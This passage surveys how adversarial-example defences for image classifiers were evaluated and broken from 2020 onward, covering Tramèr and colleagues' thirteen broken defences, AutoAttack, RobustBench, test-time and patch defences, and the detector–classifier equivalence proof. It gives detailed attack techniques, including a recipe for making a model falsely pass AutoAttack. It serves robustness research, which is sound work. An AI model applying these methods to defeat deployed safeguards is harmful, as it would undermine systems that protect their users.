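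Readers can also check the comparisons with earlier work. If a defence's designers claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, new papers should quote 80%. It is equally misleading to compare a new defence's 90% accuracy under old attacks with an older defence's 10% under an adaptive attack. If attackers have already broken a similar defence, the same attack may work on the new one unchanged. Carlini and colleagues said this had happened unfortunately often.

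"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" sorted its checklist into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases, but warned that it was "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could probably pass every item, while Mądry and colleagues' model, among the strongest then known, did not pass them all. Attackers therefore have reason to look closer at a defence that fails a check, but no good reason to skip one that passes them all. They had many defences to choose from, because only about one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

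### Choosing the thirteen

In early 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether better evaluation had produced better defences. They selected thirteen defences and broke them all. Each had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, which meant that independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. Each also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two defences shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same circumstances, the team kept only one.

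Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways, so they didn't bias the results by dropping defences they couldn't break. The thirteen still aren't a representative sample, because a popular idea counts only once however many papers use it, and the team chose the defences partly by guessing how each would fail. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, described them as defences that "looked interesting".

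The result therefore can't show what share of all defences would break. Even a random sample of thirteen would leave doubt, because if one defence in five were sound, all thirteen would still be breakable about one time in eighteen (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Comparing the result with the seven of nine from ICLR 2018 can't establish a trend either, because Athalye and colleagues had taken every defence that met their rule. The thirteen breaks do show that a defence can pass expert review and its designers' own adaptive attacks and still fail. The defences also used such varied ideas that it is hard to blame one bad approach.

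### From reading to attack

The team first read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, then read the code, which was available publicly or on request for all thirteen. From this they formed hypotheses and built a first attack by choosing a loss function and a method for optimising it. When an attack fell short, they revised it using what they had learned.

Tramèr and colleagues also described the attacks they tried that failed. Earlier attackers had usually published only the final attack, which the team suspected was partly why designers copied old attacks without learning how to invent new ones.

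The table shows what they changed in each case. Percentages are robust accuracy, mostly on CIFAR-10. Where there are two, the first is the designers' figure.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the k largest values in each layer | Estimated smoothed gradients by sampling | 50.0% → 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects images whose logits shift unusually when it adds noise | Imitated the logits of a natural image | 0% |
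| Generative classifiers | Combines four scores per class and rejects unusual results | Attacked the one score that mattered | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | Included the compression in the attack | Median of 14.8 pixels changed, against 15 with no defence |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains with a new loss function | Attacked that loss function directly | Under 0.5% |
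| Error-correcting codes | Takes a vote among many two-way classifiers | Removed steps that disrupted the gradients and tried each wrong label | 57% → 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several models to differ in their predictions | Used larger steps, more steps and repeated attempts | 48% → 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among three models with different numerical precision | Averaged the models' probabilities | 1.5% |
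| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | Corrected the target for the partial transcript | 100% attack success with a slightly larger change |
| Mixup inference | Averages answers over blends with other images | Averaged gradients over the blends | 57% → 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | Averaged over the random choices | 15% |
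| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Checks each label with a detector for that class | Targeted one label and its detector at a time | 30% → 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that are sensitive to noise or far from any other label | Built images that pass both tests | Under 1% |

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent, because each extra component could introduce an error and would make a failed attack harder to diagnose. They attacked the whole defence if they could compute gradients through it, and if it had many parts, they looked for the few that mattered. The generative classifier had several random models, four scores per class and a separate rejection test, and its designers had attacked everything at once without success. Only one of the four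 scores had much influence on the label, and Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by attacking that one.

Athalye and colleagues had had to develop new techniques in 2018, but Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing ones. They regard BPDA, one of the 2018 techniques, as a last resort, and it could be a distraction. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* had used it inside a loss function with four weighted parts. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point close to the boundary between two labels.

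### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All is designed to mask gradients. Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This defence replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two values, a = 2.01 and b = 2.00, and the model computes a score by subtracting b from a after the activation function. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. With ReLU, the score is 0.01, and a small change to the image that swaps the two values lowers it to −0.01. With k = 1, only the larger value survives, so the same swap makes the score jump from 2.01 to −2.01. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reveal this jump because it depends only on a. Judging by the gradient, lowering a by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.01.

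Tramèr and colleagues treated these jumps like the noise in a randomised defence and averaged over them. One common way to estimate a smoothed gradient is

g ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)] / σ

where the uᵢ are random directions and σ is a small distance. Each term measures how much the loss changes after a small move in one direction. Some of these moves cross a jump, so the average points towards the places where the label changes.

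They used 20,000 small changes for each estimate and ran PGD for 100 steps, or about two million altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had also been adversarially trained. Adversarial training alone leaves a CIFAR-10 model with well over 40% accuracy at the usual bound, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the model far less robust.

The likely reason, as with thermometer encoding in 2018, is that the masked gradients also weakened the attack used in training. ME-Net combined with adversarial training was also less robust than adversarial training alone. When a paper reports a large gain from adding a new component to adversarial training, it is therefore worth comparing the combined defence with plain adversarial training under a stronger attack.

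### When the loss function rewards the wrong image

A gradient attack changes an image to raise a loss function, but the attacker wants a wrong label that the defence accepts. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can end up with an image that doesn't fool the defence, so extra steps and better gradients don't help.

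In asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier first chooses a label, and a detector trained for that label then scores the image. The defence rejects the image if the score is too low. An attacker therefore needs only one wrong label and a high enough score from that label's detector. The designers' own adaptive attack had the right components, but it was designed to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once.

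In a simplified version, the true label is "cat", the wrong labels are "dog" and "bird", and a detector accepts any score above zero. The attack has found two images that the classifier labels "dog":

| | "Dog" detector | "Bird" detector | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | +1 | −4 | −3 | Accepted as "dog" |
| Image B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Rejected |

An attack that maximises the sum selects image B, although only image A fools the defence. The "bird" detector's score is irrelevant because the defence never uses it for an image labelled "dog".

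Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label in turn, raising the classifier's score for that label and the matching detector's score together, and kept the best result. At 8/255, this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The defence also had a version without the classifier, which outputs the label whose detector gives the highest score. That version's accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below ordinary adversarial training.

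The Odds Are Odd detects adversarial images by adding noise to an image and checking how far the logits move. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, tends to produce images that are more sensitive to noise than natural ones. PGD has a stronger effect on the classifier and produces images that are less sensitive than natural ones, which can also reveal the attack. The team therefore picked a natural image x* from another class and minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖², where z gives the logits, so that the altered image x′ would respond to noise much as a natural one does. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the noise.

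These cases complicate Carlini's claim that the defences failed in basically the same way as those of 2018, by making gradient descent difficult. That explanation fits k-Winners-Take-All and several others. But Tramèr and colleagues, including Carlini, also described inconsistent loss functions as a separate and deeper problem, which an attacker looking only for gradient masking would miss.

### Why the designers' adaptive attacks fell short

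Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nearly all thirteen defences had faced an adaptive attack, and Carlini put the number of exceptions at three. The study's accounts of the individual defences put the number tested this way at nine or ten. The papers on the sparse Fourier transform and error-correcting codes contained no adaptive test, and the longer version of the study adds Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy to these exceptions. EMPIR is borderline because its designers described only standard attacks, but their code included a gradient estimate similar to BPDA. Counting EMPIR as tested gives ten, which matches Carlini's three exceptions.

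Several designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. ME-Net's designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction step but didn't average over the random choice of pixels. Mixup inference's designers averaged adversarial examples from several standard attacks, but this didn't account for the random blending and worked no better than the individual attacks.

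Other papers ran a suitable attack badly. Ensemble diversity tried several attacks, but they were very similar and ran for only ten steps, each a tenth of the bound. Starting from the original image, such an attack can reach the edge of the bound only if every step goes in the same direction. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps then reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A newer attack, which didn't exist when the paper was published, reduced it to zero.

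Temporal dependency, a defence for speech recognition, had originally been tested against three attacks, one of them close to the attack that eventually worked. That one did not always fool the detector, even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, which is one of the five warning signs from 2018. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of an error somewhere. They found that the attack needed to compare the partial transcript with the start of the attacker's chosen sentence, rather than with the model's current transcript of the full recording. After this and some smaller corrections, the attack succeeded every time. The median change needed was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended model.

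By 2020 almost every paper could say its defence had been "tested against an adaptive attack", so the claim was weak evidence of robustness. The value of such a test depends on whether the attack suits the defence. Tramèr and colleagues warned against treating their own attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Automation didn't solve the problem either, since AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

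The team did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. Some versions might improve robustness, but the designers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show it. ME-Net's remaining 15% accuracy may reflect real robustness, since it fell no further when the team removed the reconstruction step and attacked the trained network directly. Designers from twelve of the thirteen papers replied to the team and confirmed the results.

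### Why weak evaluations get published

Carlini gave three causes, based on his own experience rather than data. One is that evaluating a defence is hard, especially for researchers who trained in machine learning and haven't learned to think like an attacker.

Conferences also had too few expert reviewers. The latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between fifty and a hundred defence papers, so some were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't spot a weak evaluation. If a conference received 75 papers, assigned three reviewers to each, and filled a random half of those places with experts, about nine papers would have no expert reviewer. Carlini and his three colleagues had broken thirteen defences in two months. At that pace they could test about 78 a year, fewer than the 150 to 300 that the three conferences received.

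Designers also had no reason to break their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini thought people with limited time were unlikely to spend it on work that nobody required and that could only hurt their chances of publication. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberately running a weak test.

He added that reviewers seemed to want high accuracy under every threat model and turned down good papers with narrower claims. If he was right, reviewers at a leading conference favour the most ambitious claims, which are also the most likely to be wrong.

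### Attempts to change the incentives

Reviewing has come under more pressure since then. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, but finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. Large conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to an accepted paper. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each critique to the paper it criticises. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. NeurIPS published their proposal in its track for position papers.

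One objection is that good refutations already get published. Athalye and colleagues' attack on the ICLR 2018 defences, for example, won a best paper award at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and sometimes have ties to it. Another objection is that refutations can be wrong. Researchers who had reported that a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere wasn't robust later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would invite the original designers to take part in the review, which seems sensible because Carlini's 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning targeted a faulty copy of the defence.

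NeurIPS has since taken a smaller step. It announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a community experiment, would become an official track of the 2026 conference, and that careful failures to reproduce a result would count as much as confirmations. According to the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each study first, and the papers don't appear in the conference proceedings.

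The track only partly suits attacks on defences. An attacker can often reproduce a designer's figures and then show that a better attack produces much lower ones, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues preferred "refutations" to "reproducibility". NeurIPS invites studies of whether claims hold more generally, so some attacks may qualify. But it accepts only studies of work published since 2025, which excludes all thirteen defences, and it offers nothing to designers who break their own defence before publishing it.

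## 2020–2022: standard attacks and leaderboards as a first filter

Four experts needed two months to break the thirteen defences of 2020, but many published claims take far less work to refute. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that anyone can run on an ordinary image classifier without choosing settings. Croce and Hein had noticed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly, and blamed the need to tune each attack by hand for each new defence.

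### Four attacks that need no tuning

AutoAttack's first two attacks are versions of PGD that correct two weaknesses. One is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which designers often choose badly. Auto-PGD begins with steps twice as large as the bound and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the most damaging image it has found.

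The other weakness is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. As defensive distillation had shown, multiplying every logit by 100 can turn the gradient of this loss into zeros without changing any label. AutoAttack's first attack still uses cross-entropy, but the second uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, the maximum runs over all other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If "cat" is correct and the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so the attacker still has a gradient to follow. The loss becomes positive once a wrong label has a higher logit than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong label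 at a time and tries nine, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces another label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

This variety matters because most of the four attacks fail badly on some model. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but fell to 0% under the DLR attack. At worst, FAB trailed the best attack by 59 points and Square Attack by 70, while the DLR attack never trailed by as much as 12.

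### Claims that fell without an expert

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, mostly from leading conferences. Of the 49 models that made no random choices, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy fell in all nine of these tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

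The models weren't a random sample, since some designers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. Even so, the results changed which defences were worth an expert's time. If AutoAttack can cut a defence's claimed robustness by 30 points, the designers can find that out themselves before they publish, with a few hours of computing. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the minimum test for any new defence, and it largely has. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 defence paper, describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

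Readers should check whether a paper used the full version. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's.

### What RobustBench accepts

An earlier website, RobustML, had collected claims and relied on volunteers to submit attacks on them, but too few did. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) instead ran AutoAttack on every entry in *RobustBench* and added a column for the lowest accuracy any other attack had achieved. Designers must publish a paper and share their trained model, though the leaderboard can temporarily list an entry without the model and mark it as unverified.

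RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- The model makes no random choices when it classifies an image.
- The model doesn't run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

These conditions roughly match the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. A standard attack on an excluded model may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so an attacker has to adapt the attack by hand.

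A defence that doesn't meet the leaderboard's conditions can still be robust. Randomised smoothing, for example, makes random choices but comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues accepted that their conditions could bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Until then, a high AutoAttack score for such a defence is weak evidence of robustness, and an attacker has to judge it some other way.

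AutoAttack can also fail on a model that meets all three conditions. It cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose discontinuities make its gradients misleading, from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%. More than 10 points of that fall came from Square Attack, the only black-box attack of the four. A black-box attack succeeding where gradient attacks fail was one of the warning signs from 2018. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

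The same defence, k-Winners-Take-All, came up when Tramèr and colleagues submitted their study to NeurIPS. One reviewer asked why they hadn't used black-box attacks on all thirteen defences, and another asked how many of the thirteen needed a hand-built attack. The team replied that AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to about zero. Five of the thirteen were detectors, for which the hard part is choosing the right loss function. AutoAttack also couldn't be applied directly to the speech-recognition defence or to the one designed for changes to a few pixels.

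They also described how to defeat AutoAttack deliberately. A designer could start with a model on which FAB and Square Attack already fail, then add a rounding step that blocks the two PGD attacks. The model would pass AutoAttack, although BPDA would easily get around the rounding. RobustBench's first condition excludes this trick, but an AutoAttack score reported on its own might not rule it out.

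The two teams have similar views on adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues said that defences of this kind usually need no adaptive attack, because the training changes only the weights of an otherwise ordinary classifier. Results for Mądry and colleagues' model support this. Researchers have attacked it many times, and when RobustBench was published, the two best attacks gave scores only 0.03 points apart. Another month of expert attacks on such a defence would probably change its score very little.

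### Scores above the leaderboard

The best robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% by 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a model by Wang and colleagues fifth, with 70.7% according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, about three points below the best. The leading models of 2021 all used variants of adversarial training with improvements such as extra data.

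A claim of 80% for a new defence would therefore imply almost as much progress as the field made in those five years. That is possible, but a faulty evaluation is more likely. In Croce and Hein's tests of deterministic CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the four highest claims were 68.7%, 66.9%, 62.5% and 60.6%. Under AutoAttack, the figures fell to 36.45%, 26.93%, 59.53% and 36.64% respectively. Only the third claim was close to correct, and that model had been trained adversarially with extra data.

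HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* currently lists Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All, a randomised network, at 82.6% under AutoAttack. That is almost nine points above the top of RobustBench, which wouldn't accept the network because it is randomised. The score makes the defence an obvious candidate for an attack that averages over the random choices, but doesn't prove that the defence is broken.

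The comparison is fair only between defences tested on the same dataset with the same bound, and preferably on networks of similar size. It also misses many weak defences, because a false claim of 50% does not look suspicious beside a record of 73.71%.

### Defences that adapt to each image

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine recent defences that do extra computation each time they classify an image. Most are meant to clean the image first, and the others adjust the network or pass the image through an iterative layer. RobustBench excludes such defences under its third condition.

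The table compares each defence with the same classifier without the extra work. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those in the second row, which are at 2/255.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes image features through a stabilising equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects values in the inner layers | 50%, or 34.5% as rebuilt | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
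| Changes the image to raise the loss for all labels together | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Changes the image to make the classifier more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the answers for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the image with a single gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Cleans the image until a detector accepts it | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
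| Tries to reverse the attack using other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and then removes it | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine reported figures were too high, and four of the defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse. The last defence helped a non-robust classifier, but a small adversarially trained model would have done better with a fraction of the computation.

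Part of the problem was how several designers had used AutoAttack. They ran it on the plain classifier and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it can't fool the model, and the plain classifiers were already robust, so most of the "adversarial" images were clean photographs. For the defence in the first row, this test gave 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging version of every image, including those that hadn't fooled the plain classifier, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

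Some of the published results already looked wrong. In the tests of the fifth defence, FGSM often lowered accuracy more than PGD did. For the eighth, accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack but 63.83% under a simpler attack.

An attacker can predict from the fourth defence's description alone that it will fail. The defence finds the classifier's predicted label and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that label. This almost never changes the label, so the defence has the same adversarial examples as the plain classifier and can only make them harder to find. RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, left both with 66.6% accuracy.

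A useful test of any component added to a model is to attack the model with and without it. If an attack that uses neither confidence scores nor gradients does equally well in both cases, the component has probably only hidden the adversarial examples.

### Searching over known attacks

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with existing techniques but concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". One reviewer suggested turning the techniques into automatic strategies, and Yao, Bielik and colleagues did roughly that in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021).

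Their program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers one at a time and applying BPDA to awkward ones. It then searches over attack methods, their settings and loss functions. Each round tries 64 combinations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats with more images until one combination is left. The next round looks for an attack that works on the images where earlier attacks failed. The program usually combines three attacks found this way and always checks the results on the original defence.

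Yao and colleagues ran their attack search on 24 models. On ten of them, the attacks it found fooled the model on between 3.0% and 50.8% more images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast, not counting the time spent on the search.

The gains depended heavily on the type of defence. For five adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points, perhaps partly because the search produced only variations of Auto-PGD for these models. Another automated search, Composite Adversarial Attacks, had improved on AutoAttack by at most about one point for models of this kind. Later work has aimed partly to save time. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) assembles AutoAttack's components automatically to reach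 high success rates in fewer steps.

AutoAttack could greatly overestimate the robustness of unusual defences. A detector by Stutz and colleagues had 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 11 points above the best RobustBench entry of the time. The search reduced this to 39.54% with three attacks and 26.87% with eight. Stutz and colleagues had already cut accuracy to 31.6% by combining their own adaptive attack with black-box attacks, so an attacker would have got a much better estimate from their paper than from AutoAttack.

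The search's results also depended on how much computing time it had. On an adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All at 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy, and the search lowered this only to 63.56% at its normal limit of a few seconds per image. With a limit of 30 seconds, it lowered accuracy to 17.7%, but the search took about 26 hours on one graphics card and the attack another 38.

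The search also came close to the best hand-built attacks in three comparisons. It did better than the designers' own attack on the detector by Stutz and colleagues, but slightly worse than Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on two other defences. On k-Winners-Take-All, the search left 2.31% accuracy and the hand-built attack left 0.16%, but Yao and colleagues had removed the method known to break that defence from the search. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, AutoAttack left 6.25%, the search 3.07%, and the hand-built attack 0%. Yao and colleagues thought their program could not invent new kinds of attack, and researchers have since given that task to language-model agents. But for a defence that fails in a familiar way, a day of automatic search could replace much of the trial and error of building an attack by hand.

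### Dummy classes

A later type of defence satisfies all three RobustBench conditions and still misleads AutoAttack. It adds a dummy class for each label, so a CIFAR-10 model has 20 outputs instead of 10. The model learns to put ordinary cat images in "cat" and adversarial ones in "dummy cat". When the model is used, it reports both as "cat".

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* why standard attacks fail. These attacks lower the correct label's logit until some other logit is larger, and the dummy's is the easiest to raise. Suppose an attack changes the logits to 3 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". By the usual measure it has succeeded, because "cat" no longer has the largest logit, but the model still outputs "cat". To fool the model, the attacker has to raise "dog" above both.

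Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes down both logits and gives more weight to whichever is larger. If z_y is the correct label's logit and z_d its dummy's, the weight on the correct label is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_d)))

and the weight on the dummy is 1 − α. The constant c controls how sharply the attack switches between them. With c = 1 and the logits above, α is about 0.27, so the attack puts most of its effort into lowering "dummy cat".

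On the leading version of the defence, AutoAttack left 58.61% accuracy after about 4,900 steps. The new attack pushed accuracy below that within three steps and to 32.01% after 100. A 1,000-step version of the attack lowered it to 29.52%. On two other versions of the defence, the new attack lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack had, from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

This is the inconsistent loss that Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2020, so neither better gradients nor extra steps would have helped AutoAttack. The score of 58.61% wasn't an obvious warning, since it is far below the leaderboard's record. It looks more suspicious beside models of the same size, because the defended network was a small ResNet-18, and a similar network on RobustBench had needed 100 million additional synthetic training images to reach 58.5%. The clearest clue was the unusual way the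 model turned its raw outputs into a final answer. When a defence does this, an attacker should check that raising the standard loss still pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

### Complex and random patch defences

Some attackers place a printed patch with a conspicuous pattern on an object instead of slightly changing the whole image. The patch can hide a person from an object detector, a program that finds and labels things in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors.

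Their main comparison is a static evaluation, because they designed the patches to fool the detectors, not the defences. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. The score averaged 30.74 without a defence and about 76 with each of the three best defences.

Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences adaptively and found that most were much weaker. They concluded that defences were relatively robust if they were complex or random, or if they looked for properties common to all patches. PAD, which finds patches with a large image-segmentation model, held up best, and they say this model makes gradients difficult to optimise. DIFFender held up better than a similar defence, which they attribute to the randomness of its image generator.

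Both explanations concern how hard the attack was to run, and they would fit gradient masking as well as robustness. Earlier defences had looked strong for the same reasons. The accuracy of random image resizing fell to 0% in 2018 once Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices. The slowest of the nine test-time defences, which multiplied computing time by 518, fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. Another of the nine, which added and removed noise, lost more than half its accuracy when Croce and colleagues averaged 200 runs per step.

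Slow defences are more likely to be tested with weak attacks. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 1,000 attack steps on a single image would take more than eight hours, not counting the time to compute gradients.

The argument is stronger for two other defences: Zmask, which looks for extreme activity inside the network, and Jedi, which looks for unusually complex image regions. Zheng and colleagues found that a patch designed to avoid these features is also much less able to fool the detector. This would limit attackers, although a better attack might still find patches that avoid the features and fool the detector. However, neither defence was strong to begin with. Even against patches designed without them in mind, average precision was only 56.71 with Zmask and 58.85 with Jedi, compared with 56.23 with DIFFender.

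PAD and DIFFender are therefore reasonable targets for a stronger attack. For DIFFender, an attacker could follow the 2019 advice on randomised defences. For PAD, the attacker could replace the segmentation model with a simpler one when computing gradients. Letting the patch cover the whole picture would show whether either attack works at all.

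## 2021–2022: ways to judge a claim before building an attack

RobustBench doesn't list detectors, so a reader has no record to compare a high detection score with. Suppose the designers of one CIFAR-10 defence claim 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. That would look suspicious, because in 2021 the best model trained without extra data reached about 79% at that bound. A second defence can also reject images. Its designers claim that, for 90% of images, it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every version within 8/255. This claim is harder to judge, because the bound is twice as large but rejecting an odd image sounds easier than labelling it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved the two claims equivalent if computing time doesn't matter.

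### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either outputs the right label or rejects. The theorem states that anyone who has a detector with robust error β at distance ε can build a classifier with robust error at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier's clean error is no higher than the detector's. Given a possibly altered image x̂, it works as follows:

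1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that the detector accepts, and output the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an original image x of a cat on which the detector is robust, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that image can be:

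d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

A robust detector never accepts an image within ε of x and gives it the wrong label, so x′ also gets the label "cat". The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector was robust.

An image with a single grey pixel shows where the factor of two comes from. The pixel's value is 100, its label is "cat", and the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 levels. From 92 to 108, then, the detector either outputs "cat" or rejects. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches all values within 4 levels of it. If the attacker moves the pixel to 104, the search runs from 100 to 108 and can find only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 106, the search runs from 102 to 110, and the detector may accept 109 as "dog". The classifier is therefore guaranteed to be robust only to changes of up to 4 levels, half the detector's 8.

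Tramèr took the idea from coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What fourteen detectors implied

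Miller and colleagues (2019) published a CIFAR-10 detector whose reported results amount to 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30% robust accuracy at that distance.

Most detector papers don't state robust accuracy directly, but readers can often work out a minimum. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that their CIFAR-10 detector mislabelled 5% of clean images, wrongly rejected up to 20% of natural ones, and missed up to 19% of adversarial examples at an L2 distance of 4. These errors add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. It may be higher, because the sum counts some images twice. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at distance 2. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than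 enough to replace a typical digit with one from another class.

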